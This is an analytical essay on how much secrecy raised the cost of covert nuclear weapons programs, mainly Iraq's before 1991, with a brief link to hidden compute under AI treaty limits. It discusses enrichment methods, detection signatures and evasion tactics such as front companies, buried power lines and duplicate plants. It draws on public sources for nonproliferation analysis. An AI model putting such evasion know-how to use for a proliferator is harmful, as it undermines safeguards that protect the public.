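# Estimating the extra cost of secrecy in covert nuclear weapons programs

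## What covert nuclear programs hide and how the extra cost is defined

In a covert nuclear weapons program, a state tries to build nuclear weapons while hiding the work from other governments and international inspectors. Secrecy has been the normal approach for most of the nuclear age. China tested its first device in 1964, and over the next three decades no country advertised that it was developing nuclear weapons, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a background study for the US Congress. India exploded a device in 1974 but called it peaceful.

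Hiding a nuclear weapons program costs extra money because a state may build in awkward places, buy through middlemen, or choose a worse technology that attracts less notice. The size of this extra cost, called the concealment premium, matters for arms control because an inspection regime that doubles what a cheating state pays for each bomb does some good even if it catches nobody. The same reasoning applies to proposals to limit the training of large AI models by law or treaty, since a developer might hide its computers to evade the limit. The best evidence on the cost of hiding a large industrial project comes from nuclear history, above all from Iraq before 1991.

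### Why fissile material dominates the cost

The core of a nuclear weapon is a few kilograms to a few tens of kilograms of fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235, and weapons programs usually seek about 90 percent. Raising this share, called enrichment, is hard because the two main isotopes of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by just over one percent. Making plutonium instead requires a reactor to irradiate uranium and a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve the intensely radioactive spent fuel behind heavy shielding and extract the plutonium.

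The plants that produce fissile material take most of the money. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the $1.89 billion that the United States spent on its wartime bomb project through the end of 1945. About 80 percent went to these plants and 4 percent to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The proportions are similar in a much smaller program. The Office of Technology Assessment, adapting an estimate by Stephen Meyer, put the cost of an open program aimed at roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year at $120–300 million in 1992 dollars. Designing and making the first weapons accounts for $20–65 million of that, or about a fifth. The rest pays for the mine, the mill, the fuel plant, the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the work of getting them to run.

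Weapon design is also much easier to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that a state can do the final weapons work in small laboratories or dispersed buildings, which is why monitoring has long focused on fissile material. The plants that produce this material are both more expensive and harder to hide, so an estimate of the premium can focus on them and miss little of the extra cost.

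### Enrichment methods and what outsiders can observe

Enrichment plants work in stages. Each stage splits uranium into two streams, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer, and engineers link the stages until the richest stream reaches the level they want. The effort is measured in separative work units (SWU). Making 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent from natural uranium takes just under 5,000 SWU, while fueling one large power reactor for a year takes more than 100,000. A plant that makes enough for about one bomb a year is therefore very small by commercial standards.

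Three uranium enrichment methods matter most for the history of covert programs. In gaseous diffusion, pumps force a uranium gas through porous barriers that lighter molecules cross slightly faster. A gas centrifuge spins the same gas in a fast rotor, which concentrates the heavier molecules near the wall. Electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which dates from the Manhattan Project, uses machines called calutrons. They fire a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. Operators must stop and partly dismantle the machine to remove the product. The figures below come from the Office of Technology Assessment. A capacity of 4,000 separative work units (SWU) a year is enough to produce about 20 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent.

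| Method | Stages to reach 90 percent | Electricity per SWU | Power needed for 4,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 3,500–4,000 | 2,500 kWh | 1.2 megawatts |
| Gas centrifuge | 40–90 | 100–200 kWh | 0.05–0.1 megawatts |
| EMIS | 2–3 | 20,000–30,000 kWh | 10–15 megawatts |

EMIS needs at least a hundred times as much electricity as modern centrifuges to make the same product. That power has to come in through substations and cables, and it leaves as heat. An EMIS or diffusion plant that made ten bombs' worth a year might be detectable by its heat alone, while a small centrifuge plant would not. Reactors are harder to hide. Overhead infrared sensors should easily detect a reactor that produces 40–50 megawatts of heat, enough for at least a bomb a year, if it is above ground and away from heavy industry. Reprocessing plants release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments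 may detect from 10 kilometers away or more.

Purchases leave a trail too. Centrifuge builders look for maraging steel, an unusually strong alloy, and EMIS builders need large iron magnets, high-voltage power supplies and vacuum equipment in quantity. Most of these goods have innocent uses, so the pattern of orders reveals more than any single order. Finally, people can expose a program. A country's physicists may suddenly publish less or come home from posts abroad, and every additional employee is one more person who could talk. An Iraqi engineer who defected in 1991 told UN inspectors about a huge EMIS project that no foreign intelligence service had identified.

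### What safeguards covered before 1991

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) obliges member states without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under safeguards. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check operators' records against their own counts and measurements, and also use cameras and seals. They aim to detect in time if a state diverts a "significant quantity", which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form.

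Inspectors did not verify uranium ore or the concentrate that mills make from it, or monitor research on the non-nuclear parts of a bomb. The larger gap was undeclared plants. A member state broke the treaty if it ran one, but the IAEA had no routine way to look for them. It had the formal power to demand a special inspection, but before the 1991 Gulf War it had never carried one out at an undeclared site. Some governments saw the agency's job as checking declarations and objected to "fishing expeditions", according to the IAEA Bulletin (1997). States could also reject inspectors by nationality, and between 1976 and 1981 Iraq admitted only Soviet and Hungarian ones.

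As a result, the agency safeguarded Iraq's declared reactor fuel while a weapons program developed alongside it. Some of the secret work took place near the research sites that inspectors visited, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). The IAEA later wrote that the press had speculated for years about clandestine activities, but that nobody had given the agency hard information. The discovery of the program led to a series of reforms, which Mayhew (2023) describes as a push for credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities.

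This history affects how far anyone can generalize from Iraq's costs. Evading inspectors cost Iraq less than evading its other adversaries. It hid mostly from satellites, foreign intelligence services and the exporters who sold it equipment. A state that had to deceive inspectors with wider powers would presumably spend more, or spend on different things.

### Iraq's program in brief

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and Iraqi officials later told inspectors that the attack led them to build a secret enrichment program. From 1982, scientists at the Tuwaitha research center developed electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), with parallel work on centrifuges and other methods. From 1989, the organization running the program used the cover name Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3). Its main plant, at Tarmiya on the Tigris north of Baghdad, was to hold 70 large separators and produce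 15–30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Eight separators were running when coalition aircraft bombed the site in 1991, and by Iraq's account Tarmiya had made about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent. Davis and Kay, who both served on the inspection teams, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the program was worth perhaps $5–10 billion and had a staff of about 27,000. According to its conclusions, as reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the IAEA found no indication that Iraq had produced a weapon.

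### The definition

The concealment premium compares what a covert program pays for each unit of output with what the same state would have paid without hiding:

Concealment premium = (covert cost per unit of output ÷ counterfactual cost per unit of output) − 1

The counterfactual program is the one the same state would run, with the same goal and output, if it had no need to hide. A natural unit of output is the capacity to make one bomb's worth of fissile material a year.

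An invented example shows why the formula divides by output. Suppose an open plant would cost $1.0 billion and make one unit a year. The covert version costs $1.3 billion and makes only half a unit a year, because the builders had to keep it small and inconspicuous. Each unit of annual capacity therefore costs $2.6 billion in the covert plant and $1.0 billion in the open one, a ratio of 2.6 and a premium of 160 percent. Comparing only the two budgets would give a premium of 30 percent, because it would ignore the lost output.

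The premium is different from the share of the budget spent on hiding. In the example, the program spent $1.3 billion on half a unit that would have cost $0.5 billion at the open price, so hiding accounts for the other $0.8 billion. The premium is therefore 160 percent (0.8 ÷ 0.5), while the budget share is 62 percent (0.8 ÷ 1.3). The budget share equals the premium divided by one plus the premium (1.6 ÷ 2.6).

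A program that never finished has no output, so an analyst has to divide its cost by the capacity its builders designed for. This may understate the premium for a plant like Tarmiya, which might never have reached its design capacity. Annual capacity also ignores time. Suppose the open plant in the example starts up after five years and the covert one after eight. By the end of the tenth year, the open plant has made five units and the covert one has made one. Leaving running costs aside, the premium on material in hand by that date is 550 percent. Both this figure and the premium on annual capacity are valid, but the 550 percent already includes the cost of delay, so adding delay as a separate item would count it twice.

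### How hiding raises costs, and how it lowers them

Concealment raises costs in six main ways. In almost every case, something other than secrecy could also explain the extra cost, and the problem of attribution is deciding which explanation is right.

| Channel | What the program pays for | What else can cause the same expense |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate plant | A second site, so that exposure of the first does not end the program | Fear of air attack |
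| Second-best technology | A method that attracts less notice but costs more per kilogram | Embargo, or lack of skill |
| Indirect purchasing | Front companies, middlemen, and workshops that finish crude parts at home | Embargo |
| Disguise of sites | Buried cables, extra filters, underground construction | Safety, or protection against bombs |
| Security and compartmentalization | Guards and vetting, and teams that repeat each other's work because they may not talk | The secrecy of any military project |
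| Delay | Salaries and idle equipment while everything takes longer | Mismanagement, or technical difficulty |

Iraq supplies examples of most of these. It began building a second plant at Ash Sharqat, a copy of the one at Tarmiya. Its officials told inspectors that they gave up gaseous diffusion partly because they could not buy what they needed without drawing attention. Iraq ordered the iron cores for the EMIS magnets from Europe in a rough form that would not raise suspicion, then machined them at home. Power reached Tarmiya through an underground line from a substation several kilometers away. The site's multimillion-dollar plant for washing uranium out of used calutron parts had triple filters, which would have kept telltale traces out of the air.

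The filters show why it is hard to attribute costs to secrecy. A careful engineer might have installed some of them even in an open plant, to protect workers and recover valuable uranium. Only the cost of filtration beyond that level belongs in the secrecy premium.

Secrecy can also save money, and an estimate of its extra cost should subtract those savings. Iraq's Tarmiya plant had no ring of fences and no air defenses of its own, because either would have marked it as important. It relied instead on the military zone around it. Israel had bombed Iraq in 1981, so an openly run weapons plant there would surely have had both. A covert program may also do without a nuclear test. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that competent designers could have high confidence in a simple fission weapon without one, so a state that skips testing to avoid a seismic signal also saves the cost of test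 shafts and instruments.

Building a small plant to avoid notice is a more doubtful saving. It reduces total spending but raises the cost of each unit produced, and so raises the premium for secrecy. Centrifuges are an important exception because they are both the easiest method to hide and the cheapest. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a country that already knew how to make and run centrifuges might spend only $2–5 million to add enough capacity for 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. It added that building and operating the plant secretly might increase this cost substantially, but did not estimate by how much.

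### Why total spending and waste are different quantities

The Office of Technology Assessment also wrote that a full-scale program can cost 10 to 50 times as much as a minimal one, especially if the state works in secret and lacks outside expertise. It put Iraq's spending at over 20 times the minimum. These ratios are not secrecy premiums, because they also reflect differences in scale and expertise. Treating a ratio of 20 as a premium would wrongly put the extra cost of secrecy at 1,900 percent.

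That reading doesn't fit the definition, because the ratio compares programs with different goals and outputs and doesn't isolate the expense caused by secrecy. The minimal program aims at one or two bombs and works largely in the open or with foreign help. Iraq wanted the foundations of an arsenal, and it pursued several enrichment methods at once with little relevant experience. The agency listed secrecy as one of several reasons for the expense.

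Iraq's failure to build a bomb doesn't show how much of its spending was due to secrecy either. Suppose an air raid destroys the hypothetical covert plant the day before it opens. The state loses the whole $1.3 billion, but the part caused by hiding is still $0.8 billion. Enrichment projects can fail even when they aren't hidden from inspectors. Between 1973 and 1990, the US Department of Energy spent almost $1 billion on a laser enrichment method and produced only kilogram quantities of uranium enriched to 1 percent. Iraq's engineers were also attempting something difficult, and some of their spending would have produced little even if they had worked openly.

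### Why the choice of counterfactual changes the answer

The premium as defined so far depends on the cost of a hypothetical program. Analysts commonly use three versions of this program, often without saying which, and each gives a different premium for the same covert plant. The prices below extend the invented example, in which the covert program pays $2.6 billion per unit.

| Counterfactual | Its cost per unit | Premium |
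|---|---|---|
| Open weapons program, same embargo | $1.0 billion | 160 percent |
| Open weapons program, no embargo | $0.8 billion | 225 percent |
| Civilian plant of equal capacity | $0.5 billion | 420 percent |

The right baseline for the cost of hiding is an open weapons program under the same embargo, because it differs from the covert program only in not needing to hide. If the baseline had no embargo, the premium would also include the cost of export controls, which a state would face even if it hid nothing. Those controls exist to make weapons more expensive. *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) describes nonproliferation measures as meant to "increase the costs of acquiring these weapons".

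A civilian plant is the most misleading baseline, even though commercial plants have published prices. A civilian operator under safeguards can buy equipment that a weapons program cannot, and commercial plants are usually enormous. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that facilities making material for only one or a few weapons a year can cost tens of times more per unit than commercial ones, and that gap would exist even if the small plant were not secret. Differences in technology widen it further. A centrifuge plant producing 300 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year might cost $100–500 million, before research and development, while a calutron plant producing 15 kilograms a year would cost at least $200 million. Per kilogram of annual capacity, the calutron plant costs 8 to 40 times as much. That difference reflects both scale and technology, and none of it belongs in the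 secrecy premium unless the state could have built the larger centrifuge plant but chose not to for fear of discovery.

Even with the right baseline, choosing the scale of the open plant used for comparison takes judgment. In the invented example, the open plant made one unit and the covert plant made half. If the state wanted a full unit but settled for half to stay hidden, the lost economies of scale are a cost of secrecy, and the premium remains 160 percent. If it only ever wanted half a unit, the fair comparison is an open half-unit plant, which might cost $0.7 billion rather than $0.5 billion, and the premium falls to 86 percent. An estimate therefore needs some evidence of what the state was trying to build, as well as of what it built.

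The preferred baseline also has a weakness, because the open program it describes could hardly exist. A treaty member that announced a bomb program would face tighter export controls, probably sanctions, and perhaps an air raid. Secrecy spared Iraq much of this for a decade and let it buy equipment that suppliers would have refused to sell to an avowed weapons program. Compared with an open program facing those responses, a secret one may have cost less, which would make the premium negative. The baseline therefore has to assume that other states behave as they did and that the program merely stops paying to hide. The premium then measures what concealment cost, but not whether it was worth the money.

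## How the figures for Iraq's spending and staff were reached

An analyst needs to know what Iraq's covert program cost before estimating its concealment premium. The best-known figure, $5–10 billion, is widely cited, but most of the citations trace back to a few inspectors and officials who spoke in the second half of 1991, when the evidence consisted of bombed, unfinished or emptied plants. None of these people is on record as citing an Iraqi budget.

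### Where the $5–10 billion comes from

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, is a common source for the spending figure. Its fact sheet *Iraq Nuclear Facilities* puts Iraq's spending on uranium enrichment at $5–10 billion and attributes the figure to Thomas Pickering, then US ambassador to the United Nations, who testified before a House committee on July 18, 1991. *Aid to Iraq Must Be Controlled Externally, Says US* (Gomez 1991), a US Information Agency story on the hearing, gives no cost figure, but it was mostly about aid and sanctions, so the omission is only weak evidence that Pickering didn't give one. The figure can be checked against the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *U.N. role in the Persian Gulf and Iraqi compliance with U.N. resolutions* (1992), a 400-page record of three days of hearings. Anyone who cites the figure from the fact sheet alone should present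 it as NTI's account of what Pickering said.

Newspapers were already reporting similar numbers that week, and two of them appear in *Iraqi Nuclear Abstracts*, a collection of press summaries from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS). On July 16 the Washington Post reported an estimate of $4–8 billion from Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, who argued that the program was too expensive to be peaceful. A day later the Financial Times reported that Jay Davis, a physicist on the inspection teams, thought Iraq had probably spent up to $8 billion building its calutron plants.

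This is the same Davis who wrote the 1992 article with David Kay, in which they wrote only that the program's total value "may be on the order of" $5–10 billion. Their only reference is to Kay's October 1991 Senate testimony. It follows the sentence on staff numbers, so it may not be meant to support the dollar figure. Davis and Kay date the testimony to October 16, but the hearing record, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear proliferation* (1991), covers October 17 and 23.

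Blix appeared on the second of those days. He described undeclared enrichment programs "in the billion dollar range" in his prepared text, *Statement by IAEA Director General Hans Blix on IAEA Inspections in Iraq* (Blix, 1991). That is much vaguer than the $4–8 billion he had given reporters in July. He may have become more cautious, or he may have been speaking loosely.

Later accounts were more definite than these remarks. *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1991, presents as a revelation that Iraq had spent as much as $8 billion on calutrons, the upper limit Davis had given the Financial Times. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, the first estimate was about $5 billion and later ones doubled it. The dates don't support this sequence very well. Davis was already citing up to $8 billion in mid-July,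 and if NTI is right about Pickering, the $10 billion figure was circulating a day later.

Baram (1994), in *Iraqi Nuclear Development and the Future Threat*, estimated that Iraq's nuclear spending averaged $1.5 billion a year from 1982 to 1990, or $13.5 billion in total, which is clearly higher than the other estimates.

| Date | Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16, 1991 | Blix, summarized by CNS | $4–8 billion | Spending on the nuclear program |
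| July 17, 1991 | Davis, summarized by CNS | Up to $8 billion | Building the calutron plants |
| July 18, 1991 | Pickering, according to NTI | $5–10 billion | Spending on several enrichment methods |
| 1991 | *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek* | As much as $8 billion | The calutron program |
| October 23, 1991 | Blix | "Billion dollar range" | Undeclared enrichment programs |
| July 1992 | Davis and Kay | $5–10 billion | Value of equipment and personnel, 1981–1991 |
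| 1994 | Baram | $13.5 billion | Nuclear development, 1982–1990 |

It is safer to treat the seven estimates in the table, except Baram's, as one rough estimate that several people repeated, because they are not independent. Davis and Kay were inspectors, Blix ran the agency that carried out the nuclear inspections, and Pickering spoke for a government that supplied those inspections with intelligence.

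The figures also stay about the same even though they cover different things. Davis's $8 billion was for the calutron plants alone, while the 1992 range was for the whole program, including centrifuges, weapon design and ten years of staff. The calutron plants may have made up most of the cost, but it seems at least as likely that the estimates were too rough to show the difference.

### What an asset valuation leaves out

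Davis and Kay gave a value "in terms of equipment and personnel deployed", so their figure is an asset valuation rather than a total of payments from the program's accounts. They did not publish the calculation. The usual method is to list what is deployed, price each item and add up the prices.

The main process building at Tarmiya measured about 80 by 120 meters, and two buildings beside it held more than a hundred one-megawatt transformers. A 175-megawatt substation supplied them. The centrifuge materials included 300 tons of aluminum tubing, enough for 2,500 vacuum housings. Davis was a good person to ask about prices because he had joined the inspections as an expert on accelerators and construction.

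In July 1991, though, the inspectors were still working out what they had found. According to CNS's summary of a trade-press report from that month, the IAEA had concluded that Tarmiya's main hall could support about 100 calutrons. Davis and Kay later gave its design capacity as 70. A July estimate that priced the hall by the number of machines it could hold would have been more than 40 percent too high.

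Even a careful valuation can differ a good deal from what Iraq spent, and the difference that matters most for the premium is in purchasing. Suppose Iraq paid a middleman $1.5 million for a machine with a list price of $1 million, because the middleman would keep quiet about the customer. An inspector who finds the machine and looks up its price records $1 million, leaving out the $0.5 million that the premium is supposed to include. Davis and Kay quote a UN inspection report which concluded that some manufacturers may not have known Iraq was the final customer, but that the intermediaries "certainly were" aware of it. The amount the intermediaries charged for secrecy is unknown.

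A valuation also misses spending that left no physical trace. Iraq worked on chemical enrichment and then destroyed the laboratory building so completely that inspectors could not tell how far the work had gone. Salaries, travel and ruined prototypes are just as hard to see. Some purchases never reached the country. *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997), by Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, refers to major equipment that was still abroad because of the embargo imposed in August 1990. If Iraq had already paid for that equipment, inspectors in Iraq would not have counted the expense.

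Other errors make the figure too high. NTI reports that more than 20 factories and state industrial establishments made equipment and materials for the program. Counting a factory's full value overstates the program's cost if the factory also had other customers. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who appears to have led the program, told inspectors that the government chose enrichment partly because it would leave the country with industrial plant and trained people useful for other things. By his account, even the purpose-built facilities were not solely a weapons expense.

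Unfinished plants raise a similar problem. Davis and Kay give a cost for Tarmiya, which they describe as still under construction. If that cost is for the completed plant, it includes money Iraq had not yet spent.

Davis and Kay count from 1981, the year Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, and put Iraq's loss in that attack at $750 million in hard currency. They do not make clear whether their total includes this loss, which would be 15 percent of their low figure and 7.5 percent of their high one. Osirak was a declared reactor, and Jaffar insisted that Iraq had followed the safeguards rules for it, so any estimate of the cost of secrecy should exclude the reactor's cost.

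The timing makes it doubtful that the inspectors checked their valuation against Iraqi purchasing records. Kay's team did not seize PC-3's procurement files until September 24, 1991, more than two months after the first public estimates. In late October Blix told the Senate that the IAEA still had to catalogue, translate and evaluate the documents before it could begin to judge their value. Davis and Kay had more time before their article appeared in July 1992, but they gave the same range that NTI attributes to Pickering a year earlier.

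The range of $5–10 billion is therefore usable as an order-of-magnitude estimate for what Iraq had assembled by 1991, but it is a poor guide to what Iraq paid. Its ends are not statistical limits.

### Who the staff counts include

Estimates of the program's staff differ even more than estimates of its cost. Davis and Kay gave 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. NTI gives about 7,000 people in total for PC-3 and the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission combined, citing a CIA document from August 1991. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) page *Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3)* (2000) gives the same total and adds that the commission employed only about 2,000 people before PC-3 split off from it. The two counts almost certainly share one source, because the FAS page lists the projects that PC-3 managed in late July 1991 and the CIA document's title describes such a list. However, NTI dates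 the 7,000 to the late 1980s and FAS dates it to 1991.

The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, was less specific. Its 2004 report put the nuclear program's staff at several thousand when the program ended in early 1991. A September 1991 New York Times article, *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, gave a figure in between, citing government and private experts who estimated 10,000 or more scientists, technicians and other workers.

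| Source | Count | Date | Who it may include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Survey Group | No more than several hundred | 1982 | The enrichment office only |
| FAS | About 2,000 | Before PC-3 | The whole atomic energy commission, including its declared research |
| NTI and FAS | About 7,000 | Late 1980s or 1991 | The commission and PC-3 |
| Iraq Survey Group | Several thousand | Early 1991 | The nuclear program |
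| *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* | 10,000 or more | September 1991 | Scientists, technicians and other workers |
| Davis and Kay | 27,000 | Not given | 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers |

The number 7,000 appears twice, once for the scientists on the program and once for everyone in its two main organizations. If both counts are right and all the scientists worked in those organizations, the organizations employed no technicians, clerks or guards. One way to reconcile the counts is to assume that Kay's 7,000 "scientists" were everyone employed by the commission and PC-3, and that his 20,000 workers were in supplier factories and on building sites, but this is a guess.

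The figures also depend on which sites and teams are counted. According to the FAS list, PC-3's projects included two plants making liquid nitrogen, a group that supplied uranium ore and a factory that made ion sources for the separators. A count of everyone at those sites will be much larger than one confined to laboratories and offices. A total for the commission and PC-3 would probably leave out the centrifuge team, because the Iraq Survey Group found that the team left the commission in August 1987 and then reported directly to Husayn Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law.

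The larger count may have better evidence behind it in one respect. Kay's team found PC-3's personnel records in the same raid as the procurement files, about three weeks before he testified, while the CIA document predates that raid. It is unclear whether Kay drew the 27,000 figure from those records.

The figure of 27,000 may be the better count of people who could have exposed the program, since a machinist in a supplier factory could reveal it as well as a physicist could. Using that figure to estimate cost is risky because the price of a separator part already includes the wages of the people who made it. The price of Tarmiya's buildings, which a Yugoslav firm put up, likewise includes the builders' wages. Adding a payroll for 20,000 workers to the value of the plant and equipment could count the same labor twice.

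### Checking the total against a wage bill

Payroll offers a rough check on the $5–10 billion spending estimate, because staff numbers come partly from different evidence. The check requires a staff count for each year as well as for the peak. The Iraq Survey Group's chronology shows that the program started slowly. The enrichment office opened in January 1982 with a few hundred people at most. Iraq made its main decisions only near the end of its war with Iran. It set up a weapons project in April 1987, began building Tarmiya late that year and started on the weapons complex at Al Atheer in August 1988.

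A staffing path consistent with this would have 500 people a year from 1982 to 1986, 1,000 in 1987, 2,000 in 1988, 4,500 in 1989 and 7,000 in 1990. The figures for the intermediate years are assumptions. This adds up to 17,000 staff-years (one staff-year is one person working for one year). Multiplying the peak of 7,000 by nine years would give 63,000, nearly four times as many. If the true peak was 27,000 and staffing grew in the same proportions, the total is about 65,600 staff-years.

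The next step is to multiply by the average cost per person. The table uses three assumed averages, not Iraqi salary data, chosen to cover a wide range and include benefits as well as pay. The last column shows the effect of wrongly treating peak staffing as constant.

| Average cost per person per year | Peak of 7,000, gradual growth | Peak of 27,000, gradual growth | 27,000 people for all nine years |
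|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $85 million | $330 million | $1.2 billion |
| $10,000 | $170 million | $660 million | $2.4 billion |
| $20,000 | $340 million | $1.3 billion | $4.9 billion |

The bottom right figure uses the wrong method. At $20,000 a person, it almost exactly matches the $5 billion low end of the published range, and an analyst could easily mistake the match for confirmation. With gradual growth, the same pay and peak give $1.3 billion, about a quarter of the low end. For wages alone to reach $5 billion, average pay would have to be about $76,000 a year, even though three in four people on the payroll were workers. With the smaller peak, it would have to be about $294,000.

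The result depends on how the staff grew. If staff had grown in a straight line from 1982 to 1990, staff-years would roughly double, and the largest wage bill would rise to about $2.6 billion. The Iraq Survey Group's dates make such steady growth unlikely, and even with it, wages would account for only about half of the low estimate.

So if Iraq spent $5 billion or more, most of it went on buildings, equipment and materials. The wage check cannot confirm that Iraq spent this much, but it does show that the total depends mainly on how the inspectors priced the plant. Using a figure of 27,000 staff instead of 7,000 would change the total by perhaps a billion dollars.

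Baram's figure of $13.5 billion averages $1.5 billion a year, which is hard to reconcile with an office of a few hundred people in the early years. Even if Iraq spent $300 million a year from 1982 to 1986, a generous estimate for a staff of that size, it would have had to spend $3 billion a year for the next four years to reach that total.

### What Iraqi records could add

A recorded budget would settle much of this, but the Iraqi documents on the program are mostly technical. In August 1991 Iraq sent the UN a list of corrections to an IAEA inspection report. In this letter, *Carta de fecha 7 de agosto de 1991 dirigida al Secretario General*, Al-Anbari (1991) disputed Tarmiya's design output and the purpose of its twin at Ash Sharqat, but did not mention money. Iraq by then described the Ash Sharqat plant as a future factory for plastic coatings.

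Iraq later submitted a much longer declaration to the IAEA. The final version, from September 1996, ran to more than 1,600 pages, according to Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate. Its drafters worked mostly from memory, more than five years after the events, because the IAEA had taken the program's documents out of the country. Any spending total reconstructed this way would need checking against written records, as would the memoirs that Jaffar and other Iraqi scientists have since published.

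The Directorate put the IAEA's holdings at 1.5 million pages of technical and other documents and about nine kilometers of microfilm. Orders and invoices in that collection would be better evidence than any of the published totals, especially if they show what Iraq paid middlemen as well as what the goods were worth.

### Why the exchange rate matters

Even complete accounts would not give a single dollar figure. Iraq bought foreign equipment with hard currency and paid its own workers and builders in dinars. The official exchange rate valued the dinar far above its black-market value, so the dollar cost of anything paid for in dinars depends on which rate the analyst uses.

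The choice of exchange rate can greatly change the estimated cost of a program. Suppose a program spends $2 billion on imports and 1 billion dinars at home. The same purchases total $5 billion at an official rate of $3 to the dinar, but $2.5 billion at a market rate of 50 cents. Asset valuations can add a further complication, because an inspector may price a local building at what it would have cost in the United States instead of converting its dinar cost at either rate.

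The same exchange rate applies to the covert program and its open counterpart, but the premium avoids this problem only if both divide their spending between dollars and dinars in the same way. Secrecy can change that division. Iraq machined the rough castings for its magnets itself, whereas an open program could have ordered finished parts. In the example below, the open program has the same output as the covert one but buys more abroad and spends less at home.

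| | Covert program | Open program | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports | $2.0 billion | $2.2 billion | |
| Local spending | 1.0 billion dinars | 0.6 billion dinars | |
| Total at $3 to the dinar | $5.0 billion | $4.0 billion | 25 percent |
| Total at $0.50 to the dinar | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | None |

The premium disappears when the exchange rate changes, even though neither program has changed. The official rate tends to exaggerate the cost of work moved into the country, because it overstates what the state gave up by paying in dinars. The market rate is usually closer, but the black market is small, and its rate may reflect panic or rationing as much as the real value of labor. It is better to keep imports and local spending in separate columns for as long as possible, and to convert at both rates when a single figure is unavoidable.

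## How much of Iraq's spending was due to concealment

Whichever total an analyst accepts for Iraq, the next step is to estimate what each large item would have cost if Iraq had not needed to hide. An item that an open weapons program under the same embargo would also have bought adds nothing to the concealment premium, even if Iraq built it secretly. Tarmiya and its copy at Ash Sharqat matter most because, at the inspectors' prices, two complete plants would have cost $4–6 billion. That is at least 40 percent of the published total of $5–10 billion and could exceed the low end of that range.

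### What Tarmiya would have cost in the open

Davis and Kay put the cost of Tarmiya at $2–3 billion. Albright (1997) gives a much lower figure in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*. Albright, who took part in the inspections, cites a seized Iraqi document on the April 1987 contract with a Yugoslav firm. The firm was to put up a few tens of buildings for about $110 million. Iraq set aside another $55 million for the chemical recovery buildings and the power supply station.

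The contract was for construction, so the two figures could both be right if the equipment was very expensive. Albright counts 90 separators, of which 70 were large and 20 were smaller second-stage machines. To bring the plant to $2–3 billion, the equipment would have had to cost roughly $20–30 million per separator. A large magnet weighed over 50 tons with its coil, but that much iron and copper costs a small fraction of this sum. The rest would have had to go to power supplies, vacuum pumps and controls.

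Two other figures suggest that the inspectors' price is too high. Albright estimates that Iraq's whole enrichment effort, which covered at least five methods, cost "more than $1 billion". The Office of Technology Assessment put the minimum cost of a calutron plant with about Tarmiya's output at $200 million. Both figures are lower bounds, so the inspectors could still be right, but the calculations below use the lower prices as well as theirs.

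If the open program also chose electromagnetic separation (EMIS), it would need most of what Iraq built at Tarmiya, including the halls, magnets, transformers and chemistry. Concealment added smaller things, such as the buried power lines, which Albright says were meant to hide how much electricity the plant used. The $55 million gives a rough ceiling on this kind of expense, because it covered the power supply and the chemical buildings, where much of the disguise was. Some of that money would have been spent anyway, since any EMIS plant needs power and chemical recovery. Even if all of it were due to concealment, it would have added less than 3 percent to the cost of the plant if the total was $2 billion, or 38 percent if the total was only $200 million.

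### Three readings of the copy at Ash Sharqat

Late in 1987 Iraq decided to build a replica of Tarmiya at Ash Sharqat, about 200 kilometers northwest of Baghdad. The replica may have been a way to keep the program hidden, a backup in case Tarmiya was bombed, or simply a second factory.

Albright explains that Iraq built Ash Sharqat, a copy of its first plant, so that if an enemy identified and destroyed one plant, the other might survive undetected. He adds that only Iraqis built Ash Sharqat, so no foreign contractor could reveal it. This is good evidence that Iraq hid the copy, but weaker evidence that Iraq built it for concealment. A second plant means more construction for satellites to photograph and more workers who might talk. It helps only after someone has found the first plant, and mainly if they then attack it.

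That makes the copy at Ash Sharqat look more like insurance. According to the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, the nuclear volume of its 2004 report, one purpose of the plant was to replace Tarmiya if Tarmiya stopped working completely "for whatever reason". Iraq had reason to fear air raids because one had destroyed its Osirak reactor in 1981. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that the KGB later taught Iraqis to disguise and disperse industrial sites, and to build walls that blow away in an explosion and leave the structure standing for quick repair. Such walls help a site survive an attack but don't hide it, whereas dispersal does both.

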